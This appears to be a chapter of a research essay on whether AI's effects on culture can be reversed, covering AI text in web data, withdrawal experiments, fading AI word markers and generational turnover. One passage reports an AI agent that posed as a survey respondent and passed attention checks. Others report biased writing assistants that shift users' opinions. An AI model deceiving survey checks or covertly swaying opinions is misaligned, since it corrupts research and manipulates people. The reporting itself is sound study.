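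AI text is spreading fastest on the sites where rare variants are most likely to be. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 12 percent of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 28 percent in the least-connected group. The two lowest groups account for nearly four fifths of the overall increase. They include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Local expressions that appear on only a few web pages are probably on sites like these.

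These measurements depend on a human baseline. To learn how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, Visokay and colleagues ran them on pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text. Even after correction, their estimates of the AI-written share for 2019 range from 0.8 to 4.9 percent, depending on the group of sites. An error of a few points hardly matters when the total is 24 percent, but it matters a great deal when judging a single text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies having used AI, and a detector can't settle the question.

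### Keeping a human baseline

In 2024, Robyn Speer announced that she would stop updating wordfreq, a database she maintained of how often people use words in dozens of languages. She wrote that generative AI had polluted the data. Twitter and Reddit had also closed off or started charging for text that used to be freely available. Linguists can still use the existing database, which runs to 2021, to look up how common a word was before chatbots, but not how common it is today among people writing for themselves.

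AI-made answers can also distort surveys. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online questionnaires as a consistent persona and passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. He calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake answers, at about five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. His study doesn't show how many survey answers are fake, but some respondents do use AI. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of a small group of paid online workers had used a language model for a summarising task. Pollsters can still get human answers by interviewing people in person, which costs much more.

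People who collect text uncontaminated by AI output often compare it to steel made before 1945. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, and after 1945 the air contained radioactive particles from nuclear explosions. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, some of it from German warships sunk at Scapa Flow in 1919. The software engineer John Graham-Cumming named a website after this "low-background steel". The site lists sources of text and images from before the AI boom, such as a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022.

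The comparison with old steel overstates the problem in one respect, because steel gets used up, while anyone can copy an old dataset indefinitely. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI companies already hold large collections of earlier data. But the comparison also understates the problem, because AI text on the web does not decay as fallout does. After most nuclear testing moved underground in the 1960s, new steel gradually became clean enough for nearly every purpose.

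Text from before ChatGPT wasn't necessarily written by people. In 2024, Brian Thompson and colleagues studied web data collected mostly before chatbots became popular and found that machine translation had produced a large share of the text in many smaller languages. For those languages, a human baseline may have to come from books, newspapers and recordings.

Some researchers go further back and train whole models on old text. In late 2025, a team in Zurich and Cologne announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on dated historical documents up to cut-off years including 1913, 1929 and 1946. The 1913 version's training data contains nothing about the First World War, so a historian can question it without hindsight affecting the answers. Its answers draw only on what people printed, though, which in 1913 left out most farm labourers. The model can also pick up modern habits if developers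 use a current chatbot to teach it to converse. And since models tend to lose rare variants, the documents themselves are a better baseline than any model trained on them.

### What no filter removes

A degraded model is a fairly ordinary engineering problem. Its developer can train a replacement on older or better-filtered data, which is very expensive but doesn't require rediscovering anything. All three conditions of recovery hold because the data survive, the company wants a product that works, and it has the computers. Recovery would fail only for variants whose last copies were on pages that nobody archived, and the model's collapse would not be the real cause of that loss.

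Removing AI-made text from a dataset would still leave human writing that AI has influenced. Suppose a student learns to write letters of apology by reading dozens that a chatbot drafted for her, and ten years later she writes one without AI. A perfect detector would correctly label it human, and a dataset of certified human writing would include it. Filtering out this influence would require excluding her and everyone else who learned this way. The same is true of people who pick up words such as "delve" from reading AI text.

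This doesn't make her way of apologising permanent, since she could read old letters and decide that she prefers them. But nobody can compare how she and her generation write in 2036 with how they would have written if chatbots had never existed. A collection from 2021 can't supply that comparison, because the language would have changed over those years anyway, and the texts that could supply it were never written. The loss is therefore irreversible in the strictest sense, although it is a loss of knowledge about culture and not of a practice.

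Researchers can still limit the damage by collecting samples now from people who rarely use AI. These samples would be imperfect, since even people who have never used a chatbot read the same web as everyone else. But they would be a better baseline than samples collected from 2036 onward.

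## Experiments on what remains after people stop using AI

Over a few weeks, researchers can give AI to a random half of a group, take it away, and then test everyone. The same comparison is impossible for a whole generation. These withdrawal experiments test reversibility more directly than any other kind of evidence, but they are small and short, and their subjects are mostly students and paid online workers.

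### Five days with ChatGPT

The experiment most relevant to culture is a Peking University study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which followed 61 students for a month. Every day for a week, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and unlimited time to propose improvements to a product, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. On day 1 they all worked without ChatGPT. From day 2 to day 6, one group of 31 used it and the other 30 students did not. On day 7 everyone repeated the day 1 tasks without ChatGPT, and on day 30 they listed uses for a sponge.

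On day 6, the lists written by students using ChatGPT scored 39.8 for novelty on average, against 14.8 for the control group. A day later, without ChatGPT, they scored 17.6 against 13.0, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity had fallen back to the control group's level. That is roughly right, but a sample of 61 could easily be too small to detect a modest lasting benefit, and some results hint at one. On day 7, the former users' product ideas still scored higher for usefulness than the control group's. For day 30, the paper's text reports no difference in novelty, but one of its tables shows a significant advantage for the former users.

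The students' ideas also became more alike, and this faded less completely. The researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They then calculated the average similarity between answers, where 1 is the maximum. For the lists of uses, the results were:

| Day | Control group | ChatGPT group | Gap |
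|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone alone) | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 2 to 6 (average, one group using ChatGPT) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 7 (everyone alone) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 30 (everyone alone) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

So nearly half of the gap was still present more than three weeks after the ChatGPT sessions ended. Liu and colleagues report that the day-30 difference was highly significant (*p* ≤ 0.001). A cruder measure, which counts the character strings that answers share, also shows more overlap among the former users on day 30 (2.34 against 1.45).

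The gap was larger on day 30 than on day 7, which is odd, since one would expect the influence of five short sessions to fade. The two days used different objects, and a single object is weak evidence. The former users may have happened to think of similar uses for sponges. They may also have kept using ChatGPT during those three weeks, in which case the result partly measures continued use. Their day-30 lists also covered more kinds of use (5.4 against 4.3), and longer lists have more chances to overlap. Each student's answer appears in many pairs, so a test that treats the pairs as independent would make the difference look more certain than it is.

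*Creative scar without generative AI*, the version of this work later published in *Technology in Society*, reported that the ideas were still growing more alike months afterwards. The longer follow-up makes it less likely that the result with sponges was a fluke. But the experiment still rests on the same 61 people, and results from 31 students who used a chatbot for a week are weak evidence about a whole civilisation.

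### Whether the measure can be trusted

Embedding similarity can rise simply because texts get longer. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one common embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. Liu had earlier reported that conservative Reddit users began to sound more alike after ChatGPT's release, relative to the previous trend. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained, so length accounted for most of the finding.

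Liu and Shu then rated 31 studies for exposure to this problem. The risk was highest in comparisons over time and in studies that used embedding models not trained to compare sentences. The Peking University team's study is at lower risk because it compared random groups and used a sentence model. However, one of the sentence models that Liu and Shu tested was also sensitive to length, which could affect a gap as small as 0.06.

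The evidence for homogenization during AI use holds up better against this criticism. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who received a story idea from AI wrote stories that were more alike than those of people who worked alone. Liu and Shu remeasured the 293 stories with three embedding models and found the effect with all three.

The best overall estimate comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which combined 61 results from 19 studies. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as *d* = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen work made with AI would be more similar to its peers than one made without AI about 59% of the time. The effect is small for any one person but could add up if most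 people use the same few systems. It was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip.

de Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at the few studies that gave people a new task after they had used AI, and the similarity seemed to carry over. They called this evidence preliminary in comments to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. The Peking experiment falls within the period they searched and may well be one of those studies, so it would be a mistake to count the two as independent confirmation.

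The effect has been compared to fixation, a finding in psychology that seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything different. Fixation could help explain the Peking result. A student who has watched ChatGPT suggest using a brick as a doorstop, a bookend or a garden border may remember that sort of answer for a while. If so, seeing other kinds of examples should counteract the effect, but the experiments so far haven't tested this.

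### Reducing the effect without giving up AI

People may be able to recover some variety while still using AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) asked 200 people to write short stories and another 400 to write sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use a chatbot. Some participants could earn a bonus for technical quality, and others for standing out from the rest.

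Chatbot users with the originality bonus wrote more varied pitches than those with the quality bonus. Their stories were also more varied, but the difference was not statistically significant. They kept consulting the chatbot but copied less of its text, and their work was still less varied than that of people writing alone. Participants with more experience of AI tended to rely more on its suggestions and produce more uniform work, which suggests that practice may not solve the problem.

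Where in the process a person contributes also matters. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a person at one stage and AI agents at the others. A human planner made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and the variety persisted through the later AI stages. A human reviser also added variety, but the stories became less creative. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, letting people go back and forth with the AI over ideas also helped preserve variety.

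Developers can also change what the AI suggests. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes a technique that steers a model away from its most common answers and raised the variety of meanings in its output by 85 to 167 percent. In a trial with 16 regular AI users, 11 said they would use the strongest version for several kinds of task, compared with 3 for the ordinary systems. This very small trial suggests that more varied output need not make a product unpleasant to use.

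None of these methods has clearly eliminated homogenization in people's finished work, and all of them concern what happens while people are using AI. But they show that the effect depends on rewards and product design, both of which people can change. Recovery would then depend partly on whether teachers and employers care if essays resemble one another, since most have only asked for each essay to be good.

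### Skills after AI help

Experiments on skill often find that people perform worse once AI help is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. Of these, 191 had access to GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a solution by typing "answer?". After 12 problems the assistant was removed without warning, and everyone worked on the same three problems alone. The people who had had access to GPT-5 solved fewer of these and skipped more. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers interpreted skipping as unwillingness rather than inability.

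By then, the control group had practiced on 12 problems by hand. The AI group may have forgotten nothing and only missed this warm-up, or its members may have resented losing a tool they had relied on a minute earlier. Separating these explanations would require a third group that spent the time on something unrelated, and ideally another test a week later.

The same caution applies to studies of learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A second chatbot, which gave teacher-written hints instead of full answers, improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam scores. Judy Hanwen Shen and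 Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

In both cases people failed to gain a skill they would otherwise have gained. Evidence that people lose skills they already have is rarer, and the main example comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

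If AI caused that drop, it is alarming, because each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and the change took only months. But nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI. The centres also performed far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 against 795, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. They were also still using AI with some patients, and might have been less watchful when no green box was going to appear on the screen. The study can't show whether their detection rate would have returned after a month of working entirely without AI.

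### How long changed opinions last

AI can also change what people think, and some researchers have checked weeks later whether the change lasted. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to argue them out of it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was just as large two months later.

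Political persuasion seems to fade faster. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on political issues. Among the participants they contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original shift remained. If the shift kept fading at that rate, 5 to 7 percent would be left after three months. But the fading might also stop after the first month, and the rest of the shift might last for years. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which would happen.

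The conspiracy result may have lasted because the chatbot gave people specific facts about a theory they cared about, and few people hear much more about it from the other side. By contrast, people keep hearing opposing arguments on political issues. If this explanation is right, how long an AI-induced opinion lasts depends a good deal on what else people hear. Widespread AI use might change that, whereas a two-month experiment mostly doesn't.

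Writing aids are closer to everyday cultural influence because their users aren't looking for a debate. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) gave people an assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side on whether social media is good for society. The suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other issues, and warning people about the bias did not prevent them. These experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so they can't show whether the shifts last several days or what happens after years of repeated use.

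### Relearning, and people who never learned

None of the experiments on skill described here gave people time to practise after losing AI and then measured how quickly they recovered. This is a serious gap, because a drop in performance on the first day without AI could mean that people have lost the skill or only that they are out of practice.

Psychologists have been able to tell the difference since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, relearned them after a delay, and calculated how much less time he needed the second time. After a month he still saved about a fifth of the original time, even though he could recall little of a list before relearning it. A similar test for the endoscopists would count how many unaided examinations they needed to get back to 28 percent. If they needed only fifty, AI would have done little lasting damage to a skill that took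 thousands of examinations to build.

Only someone who has already learned a skill can show savings of this kind. The students in Peking had spent about fifteen years writing and thinking without chatbots before they spent five days with one, and the Polish doctors had trained by eye. Whether they returned to normal is evidence of how well old habits survive an interruption. A child who has always asked a chatbot for ideas has no earlier habit to return to, so if the chatbot were taken away, she would be learning to come up with ideas for the first time. Gupta and Shabista (2026) argue in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* that researchers should ask what sustained AI help may prevent people from becoming, as well as what it lets them produce. Their paper is theoretical, and a month-long experiment on adults can't provide data on children who grow up using AI.

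The closest evidence comes from Bastani's experiment, because the students were still learning the material, but it covered only four practice sessions. A proper test would follow one group of children who learned to write with AI and another who learned without it for perhaps ten years, then give both groups the same unaided tasks and the same lessons. Few parents would accept random assignment for that long. Differences between schools' AI policies may eventually allow a rougher comparison, if enough schools keep AI out and their students don't use it at home.

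Even that comparison would be an easier case than the one people worry about, because the children would have teachers who had learned to write without AI. Once those teachers retire, a class that wanted to learn that way would have to find someone else to teach them.

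## AI style in writing and speech, and the cycles of fashion

Large collections of text and speech show how people wrote and talked before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They cover far more people than any experiment, but other things also changed over the same years. Writing is harder to interpret than speech, because a text with a chatbot's habits may come from an author who has picked them up or from the chatbot itself.

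### What changed in writing

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analyses more than 880,000 texts and reports two findings that are easy to confuse.

In one observational study, researchers measured how much texts differed from one another in complexity each month, using Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts. The differences shrank in all three after ChatGPT's release, although those among the abstracts had already been shrinking for years and then shrank faster. The amount of AI text helped predict later changes in this variation on Reddit and among the abstracts, but not clearly in the news.

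When three language models polished texts that people had already written in an experiment, the variance in the texts' complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent. This shows roughly what would happen if everyone had a model polish everything they wrote. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the polishing also removed clues about the writers, making computer models six percentage points less accurate at identifying their personal characteristics. Writers who stop using the tool will return to their own style, unless they have lost it.

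Two studies of scientific papers found less narrowing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, going back to 1982. Vocabulary within papers became more varied after 2023. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper rose slightly, but the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the share returned to its old range in 2026. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.5 million papers in five fields and found that most earlier trends continued.

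These results don't contradict Sourati and colleagues, because each writer can use a wider range of words while writers as a group converge on a similar level of complexity. But the results make it risky to say that AI has homogenized writing without specifying what has become more alike.

Particular words give a clearer signal. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT model write the second halves of sentences from old news articles, then compared its endings with the real ones to list the 20 words it overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the use of these words in news rose by 15.1 percent on average, while the use of a comparison set of words fell by 4.5 percent. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the words the model overused most in 24 of the 34 languages.

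Individual languages varied widely, from a rise of 89 percent in Romanian to a fall of 33 percent in Persian. Juzek couldn't control for changes in which news sites the collection included, and the data end in 2024, too early to show much of a reversal.

### Words that reached speech

Studying unscripted speech avoids the problem of authorship, since nobody pastes a chatbot's answer into a conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous. They compared each word that ChatGPT favoured with other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release.

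In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 percent above its comparison level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically credible for only 13. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted English, but it had no similar comparison, and many of the words were already becoming more common. AI may often have sped up fashions that people had started.

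### The fall of "delve"

In March and April 2024, several papers named words that ChatGPT overused. That April, the investor Paul Graham complained on Twitter about a pitch containing "delve", and many Nigerians replied that the word is ordinary in their formal English. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to decline in scientific abstracts that month.

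In the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) compared 2022–2025 with eight earlier three-year periods and found that many more style words rose and then fell in the most recent one.

The decline may have happened because people avoided the words or because AI companies changed their models. Geng and Trotta favour avoidance, because the decline began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Podcast data also support avoidance. Across all categories, "delve" had risen by only about 9 percent, yet it later fell to 35 percent below its comparison. If usage had only returned to normal, it would have matched the comparison, so speakers who had barely adopted the word seem to have started avoiding it. However, later GPT models also used "delve"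 less than people do, so both causes probably contributed.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers who knew that a detector would scan their work wrote no differently from writers who had received no warning. This gives some reason to doubt that people will change their style to avoid sounding like AI, though a general threat of detection may influence them less than learning that one particular word is embarrassing.

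### Whether the pattern reversed or only its markers

While "delve" fell, "underscore" kept rising in the same conference papers, from 0.12 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. Geng and Trotta found that "significant" also kept rising, while "is" and "are" kept declining, a change that hardly any reader would take as a sign of AI writing.

Bekkerman and colleagues found that, of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022 and another 71 rose and then dropped, so only roughly 8 percent of the words that rose had declined by 2025. The best-known markers of AI style declined more often. Kosch and colleagues checked a published list of 17 and found that 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only 6 still showed a doubling in 2026.

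New markers have also replaced old ones. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that "rather than" was seven times as common in language-technology papers in 2026 as in 2019. They asked several models to write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-4o used the phrase no more than the 2019 authors had, but the newer GPT-6-sol used it about 18 times as often. When human authors revised their own 2026 papers, they didn't use the phrase less overall. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers, it used "rather than" a little less and the form "X, not Y" much more.

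Public ridicule doesn't always drive out a sign of AI writing, either. By 2025 the em dash was probably the most famous one, and Newser's *AI Is Stealing Our Em Dashes* describes an editor who made a journalist remove them from his work. Yet at the conference Kosch and colleagues studied, dashes between words rose by about 70 percent in 2026, to their highest level in 44 years. That is only one year, and they treat its figures as provisional. Still, the decline of "delve" is weak evidence that AI's influence on prose is fading, because several markers have reversed but the broader shift in vocabulary mostly hasn't.

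### Why fashions turn

First names are a good place to study fashion because no company advertises them and a popular name costs no more than a rare one. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson used them in *A Matter of Taste* (2000) to argue that tastes keep changing even when nothing else does. Parents want a name that others will recognise and like, but many don't want their daughter to be the fourth Jennifer in her class, so a name loses some of its appeal as it becomes common.

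Lieberson also noticed that fashions seldom reverse right away, because the recent past looks dated. They tend to keep moving in one direction until they can't go much further. By this reasoning, writers who tire of chatbot prose are more likely to adopt a new style than return to that of 2021.

Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens (2009) studied more than a century of first names in France and the United States and found that names that caught on quickly also faded quickly. Expectant parents were wary of names whose popularity had recently jumped because they expected those names to be short-lived fads. The word "delve" fits this pattern. Its use rose about ninefold in two years, then fell back to its earlier level over the next two. The finding is less reassuring about slow changes, because a decline of a few percent a year in the word "is", for example, never looks like a fad.

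Alberto Acerbi, Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist (2012) showed that such cycles can arise even if nobody wants to stand out. In their simulations, people copied one another's habits, likes and dislikes, so someone could pick up a habit from one person and a distaste for it from another. This was enough to make habits spread and then die out, and those that spread fastest also died out fastest. Models in which people only signalled their status, or copied at random, matched real fashions less well.

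AI style can spread and become embarrassing at nearly the same time. Morteza Dehghani, one of Sourati's co-authors, told Axios (*AI is changing how we write and speak*, 2026) that even people who don't use AI begin to write like it because they want to sound influential. Distaste for the style can spread through the same social pressure, for example after a colleague jokes about "delve".

Acerbi makes a broader case for cultural resilience in *Bland new world* (2026), a Nature feature on whether AI is making people think alike. According to 刘's summary in *AI与人* (2026), he argues that globalisation has reduced some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, but that new cultures keep appearing on a small scale. 刘 adds, without attributing the point to Acerbi, that people want more strongly to be distinctive when they fear readers will mistake their words for a machine's.

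This is a good reason to doubt that everyone will end up the same. It gives less reason to expect that any particular loss will be reversed, because a new online subculture adds variety but doesn't bring back a lost language.

### Where the cycle fails

Fashion can undo a change only if people see it as a sign of who they are. In 2007, Berger and Chip Heath reported that people wanted to differ from the majority more in music or hairstyles than in dish soap. Much of what AI changes in writing is closer to dish soap, since few people see the length of their noun phrases as part of their identity and few readers would admire them for it.

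People also have to notice the change. In a short experiment by Yakura and colleagues, people kept using a chatbot's word choices after the conversation ended, but only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed any pattern in its vocabulary. Even people who look for AI style disagree about what it is. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), students took neutral, opinionless prose as a sign of AI, while Wikipedia editors often pointed to editorialising. A student who adds opinions to sound human would therefore sound more like a chatbot to those editors.

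Some changes are noticeable and unpopular but too expensive to reverse. A researcher who relies on a chatbot to write in English may dislike its style but still prefer it to paying an editor or having a reviewer complain about her grammar. The old style still exists and she may want to return to it, but she lacks the means to do so.

### Go after AlphaGo

Human responses to AI have been recorded for longer in the board game Go than in writing. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, partly with moves that experts found bizarre. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed people, players made better decisions and more often played previously unrecorded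 moves.

This is evidence against the idea that AI only narrows what people do. But Shin and colleagues measured novelty by comparing moves with earlier play, so a move could count as new even if every leading player was making it. The first players to copy an AI's opening add variety to the game, but play becomes more uniform as many others adopt it.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers more than 118,000 professional games over four centuries. According to the review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), this record shows only a modest and short-lived disruption from AI. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. Someone who began measuring in 2015 could easily have blamed AI for the whole decline.

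Even so, Go players complain that games have become too similar. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which more than a third of top players' moves matched an AI's recommendations, and many players say the first 50 moves often match too. Ke Jie, a former world number one, called watching the same openings "very tiring and painful" in 2021. In online chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players with more AI feedback used a less varied set of openings as a group.

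This boredom has not brought older openings back into fashion, as it does with first names. The old games are all on record and the fans would be delighted, but a professional who plays a weaker opening for variety may lose and have to justify the loss to her sponsors.

Chess players have found a way to reduce the disadvantage of playing something new. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which makes most memorised openings useless. Both players face the same unfamiliar position, so neither falls behind by trying something new.

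## Survey evidence on generational turnover

Fashions in words or chess openings can change within a few years, but slower cultural changes often happen without anyone changing their mind. Older people die, younger people reach adulthood with different views, and the population's average view shifts. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is the people born in a given year or span of years. In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few supported one that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) uses this example to examine whether such shifts come from persuasion or from turnover.

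Whether a cultural change came through persuasion or generational turnover affects how reversible it is. People who were persuaded can be persuaded back within a few years, but undoing a change that came through turnover may take another lifetime.

### The speed of replacement

Adult life lasts about sixty years, so newcomers replace roughly one adult in sixty, or 1.7 percent, each year. Suppose 70 percent of newcomers hold some view, against 40 percent of the people they replace. The share of adults who hold it rises by 0.017 × 30, or about half a percentage point, each year. A ten-point shift takes around twenty years, and the full thirty points take sixty.

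To see how much of a real change came about this way, researchers can compare surveys from different years and check whether people born in, say, the 1950s answer differently as time passes. In Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, the question is whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share of Americans answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. The two sociologists estimated how much answers varied with birth year and with survey year, then multiplied the first by the change in the average birth year and the second by the time elapsed. This gave the following contributions, in percentage points:

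| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

The method fits straight lines, so its estimates for cohort replacement and change within cohorts don't add up exactly to the observed change. In the last period, replacement contributed about half a point a year, as in the example above, while change within cohorts accounted for 79 percent of the rise. In the first period, replacement was already pushing acceptance up, but the effect was almost invisible in the totals because existing cohorts were becoming less accepting.

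Support for same-sex marriage shows the same pattern. According to the sociology site The Society Pages, it rose from 17 to 31 percent between 2003 and 2013 among Americans born from 1928 to 1945, and from 51 to 70 percent among those born after 1980. About a third of the people who said they had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay.

### Why age, period and cohort can't be fully separated

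A person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed. Suppose that in every survey people score half a point higher for each year later they were born, and that individuals' scores never change. These data fit at least two explanations. The more obvious one is that each cohort formed its views early and kept them. The other is that birth year makes no difference, ageing lowers everyone's score by half a point a year, and current events raise it by the same amount.

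Fosse and Winship's *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (2019) explains that this ambiguity affects all straight-line trends. Interviewing the same people repeatedly doesn't remove it, because they age as the years pass. Departures from a straight line, such as a sudden jump at every age in one year, are easier to interpret. Researchers can also narrow the possible explanations by assuming, for example, that ageing doesn't make people more accepting, but the data can't prove such assumptions.

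Both explanations in the example predict the same scores as long as the trends continue. If the events stop, the first predicts that everyone's score will stay where it is, while the second predicts that scores will start falling by half a point a year as people age. So even if a survey found that young people who grew up with AI hold unusual views, it would not show whether they would keep those views without AI.

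### How rarely adults change for good

Kiley and Vaisey used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which the same adults gave three interviews over four years. They compared two explanations for why answers change. If people update their views, the second answer should best predict the third, and the first should add nothing. If people only waver around a settled view, the first answer should predict the third as well as the second does.

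One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched answers between the first and second interviews. If they had only been wavering, about half of them, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference suggests that about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, changed their minds for good.

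Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of their 183 questions. On most questions, less than 1 percent of people changed their views durably, and the share never exceeded 5 percent. Changes were more likely to last when something external supported them, such as joining a church or switching political party. Gay rights was an exception, with evidence of lasting change on all six questions. Views on legalising marijuana also became more liberal over much the same years, but mostly because younger cohorts replaced older ones.

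Four years is a short window for detecting slow change. If 1 percent of people changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, a fifth of the population would have moved after forty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer-running panels that people do change after major transitions in their lives. Kiley and Vaisey's method also misses any shift that moves everyone's answers by the same amount, because it measures change relative to everyone else. It would not detect the effect of a widely used chatbot that nudged a whole population slightly in one direction.

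### Novelists and star scientists

Writers' habits also seem to settle early. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, used software to sort the vocabulary of 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 into topics that reflect both subject and style. The author's year of birth explained 54.7 percent of the time-related variation better than the book's year of publication did. Authors changed over their careers, but much less as they got older.

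Underwood and colleagues found that the relative importance of publication year and authors' birth years varied by topic. Writing about war, mostly the Second World War, tracked publication year almost entirely, presumably because writers of all ages lived through it. Writing about horses and carriages tracked authors' birth years.

*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method on over 23,000 books. Turnover among authors mattered more than change within careers, and new authors arriving had almost twice the effect of old ones leaving.

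*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests a version of Planck's principle, to which its title alludes. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. The paper examines the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived.

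After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 percent. Outsiders' papers in the top 1 percent for citations rose the most, by about 38 percent. Hardly any of the stars could have blocked rivals directly, since only three had recently sat on grant panels and three had edited journals. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure.

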